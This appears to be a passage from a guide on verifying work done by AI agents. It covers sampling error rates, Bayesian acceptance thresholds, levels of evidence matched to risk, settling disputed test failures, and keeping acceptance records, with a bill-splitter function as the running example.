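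Even a good sample won't reveal errors that the staff can't recognise. If they notice nine in ten errors, the limit of 5% becomes about 5.5%. The result also applies only to this catalogue, since the agent may have to read a different format for the next one.

Sampling works less well for a single document in which one false claim could do serious harm. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five random claims per document, where half of the documents contain two false claims and the rest contain none. Passing this check raises the chance that a 10-claim document has no false claims from 50% to 82%, but raises it only to 53% for an 80-claim document. Reaching 80% takes 5 checks for the short document and 40 for the long one. Adding true but unimportant claims to a report therefore makes it more likely to pass, while a pass becomes weaker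 evidence that it has no false claims.

A random sample is useful for estimating the number of errors, but other samples are better for finding them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that had accepted 14,274 medical claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them and found 5 wrong. Among those on which two model judges had disagreed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. Adjusting for how rare these disagreements were, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims, about 450, were wrong. The disputed group was very small, but it is a sensible place to start checking. The errors were also easy to overlook. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

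### How much evidence to ask for

Whether 80% or 99% is good enough depends on what happens if the work is wrong. Bańka and Chudziak give a simple rule. If accepting right work gains $V$ and accepting wrong work loses $L$, accept when the probability that the work is right is at least

$$\frac{L}{V+L}.$$

If accepting wrong work does four times as much harm as accepting right work does good, the threshold for accepting is an 80% chance that the work is right. Work that passed the check in the 30% case is only just above that. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99%.

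Under the rule, the only loss from sending work back is the value of that work. If wrongly rejecting correct work causes a further loss $C$, such as a week spent repairing something that wasn't broken, the threshold falls to $L/(V+L+C)$. A strict check can easily do more harm than good when mistakes do little damage and there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's study of a coding agent with one attempt at each software issue, adding a model to filter out doubtful repairs reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. That score did not count the benefit of stopping wrong repairs, so the filter might still be worthwhile where a bad repair does serious damage.

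Most people can't put numbers on $V$ and $L$, but they can usually sort work by the harm it could do. The aviation standard DO-178C sorts aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe such as the loss of the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Sion and April note that the standard requires more verification, and more independence in carrying it out, at the higher levels.

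A rougher scale would do for most work by agents:

| If wrong work gets through | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody relies on it | the throwaway bill-splitter that the friends try on old receipts | none |
| Someone notices and fixes it | the bill-splitter they use at dinner | runs that test the four conditions |
| It leads to a bad decision that the library can reverse | the brief on late fines | sources opened for the main claims, figures recomputed, a search for omissions |
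| It does serious or lasting harm | the rule that keeps users out of each other's documents | a separate checker, planted faults all caught, tests held back for the final version |

The level of evidence required depends on how the work will be used. If a company put the friends' function into its payroll system, it would need better evidence before accepting the same few lines of code.

Lonkar proposes a framework for software that reads financial documents, with separate limits for serious errors. Reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 is serious, while a wrong letter in a description hardly matters. He compares each limit with the highest error rate consistent with the evidence, not with the observed rate. If the library will tolerate errors in 1% of its entries, finding none in 60 is not enough, because the true rate could still be above 1%.

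### Settling disputed failures

A failed check is not always a reason to reject the work. If 95% of submissions are correct, more than half of the rejections made by the check at the start of this section are mistakes. In Sion and April's experiment, invalid tests also blocked many correct programs.

When the producer disputes a failure, someone else should run the same input again and compare the result with the written criterion. If the work doesn't meet the criterion, it goes back to the producer. If the check required something the criterion doesn't, the checker corrects the check and runs everything again. If the criteria don't settle the dispute, the people who need the work have to decide and should write down their answer for the next version. The producer can supply arguments and evidence but shouldn't decide the outcome.

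### The acceptance record

Sion and April propose a report that gives each requirement a separate status. In their invented example, the rule about who may read a document is marked "verified". The rule that retrying a payment must not charge the customer twice is marked "violated", and the report includes the sequence of requests that produced two charges. Retries that reach several copies of the service at the same time are marked "not verified", because the test setup couldn't reproduce them. Sion and April don't combine the statuses into one trust score, because nobody yet knows how to weigh such different kinds of evidence against each other. The report ends with a recommendation, and a person makes the decision.

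For the corrected bill-splitter, the record could be this short:

```
Work         split(total, k), version 2
C1, C2, C4   Met in 24,012 runs.
C3           Met in the same runs. Algebra covers every bill.
Tests        Caught all three planted faults.
Assumptions  Receipt shows that the total includes tax and tip.
Disputed     One test allowed only 334, 333, 333.
             Corrected: anyone may pay the odd cent.
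Not checked  C1, C2 and C4 above 2,000 cents or 12 people.
             What happens when k is 0.
Decision     Not accepted yet. Run bills up to 100,000 cents.
             Noor, 5 March
```

No test has failed, but the tests only cover bills up to 2,000 cents, and a dinner for twelve will cost more than that. A record that said only "all tests passed" would have hidden this gap. An unchecked criterion does not count as met just because nobody found a fault. The friends can test larger bills, or Noor can accept the function for a limited use, such as parties of up to twelve.

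The record names an exact version because an agent may change the work after the checks have run. It also names a person, so that others know whom to ask if the function fails. They can then use the record to see whether nobody had checked for the fault, a check missed it, or Noor knowingly took the risk.

Over time, these records also provide the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording together how many wrong repairs a check catches, how many right ones it keeps, how many cases remain unresolved and what resources the checking uses. Similarly, Lonkar would log each human reviewer's decision with its time and reason. A team could then count how often a reviewer corrects an error, accepts one, changes something that was already right or passes a doubtful case to someone else. Some of these only become known later, when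 accepted work fails or someone rechecks a sample of it. Teams also need to recheck a sample of rejected work, because otherwise they won't find out how much of it was right.
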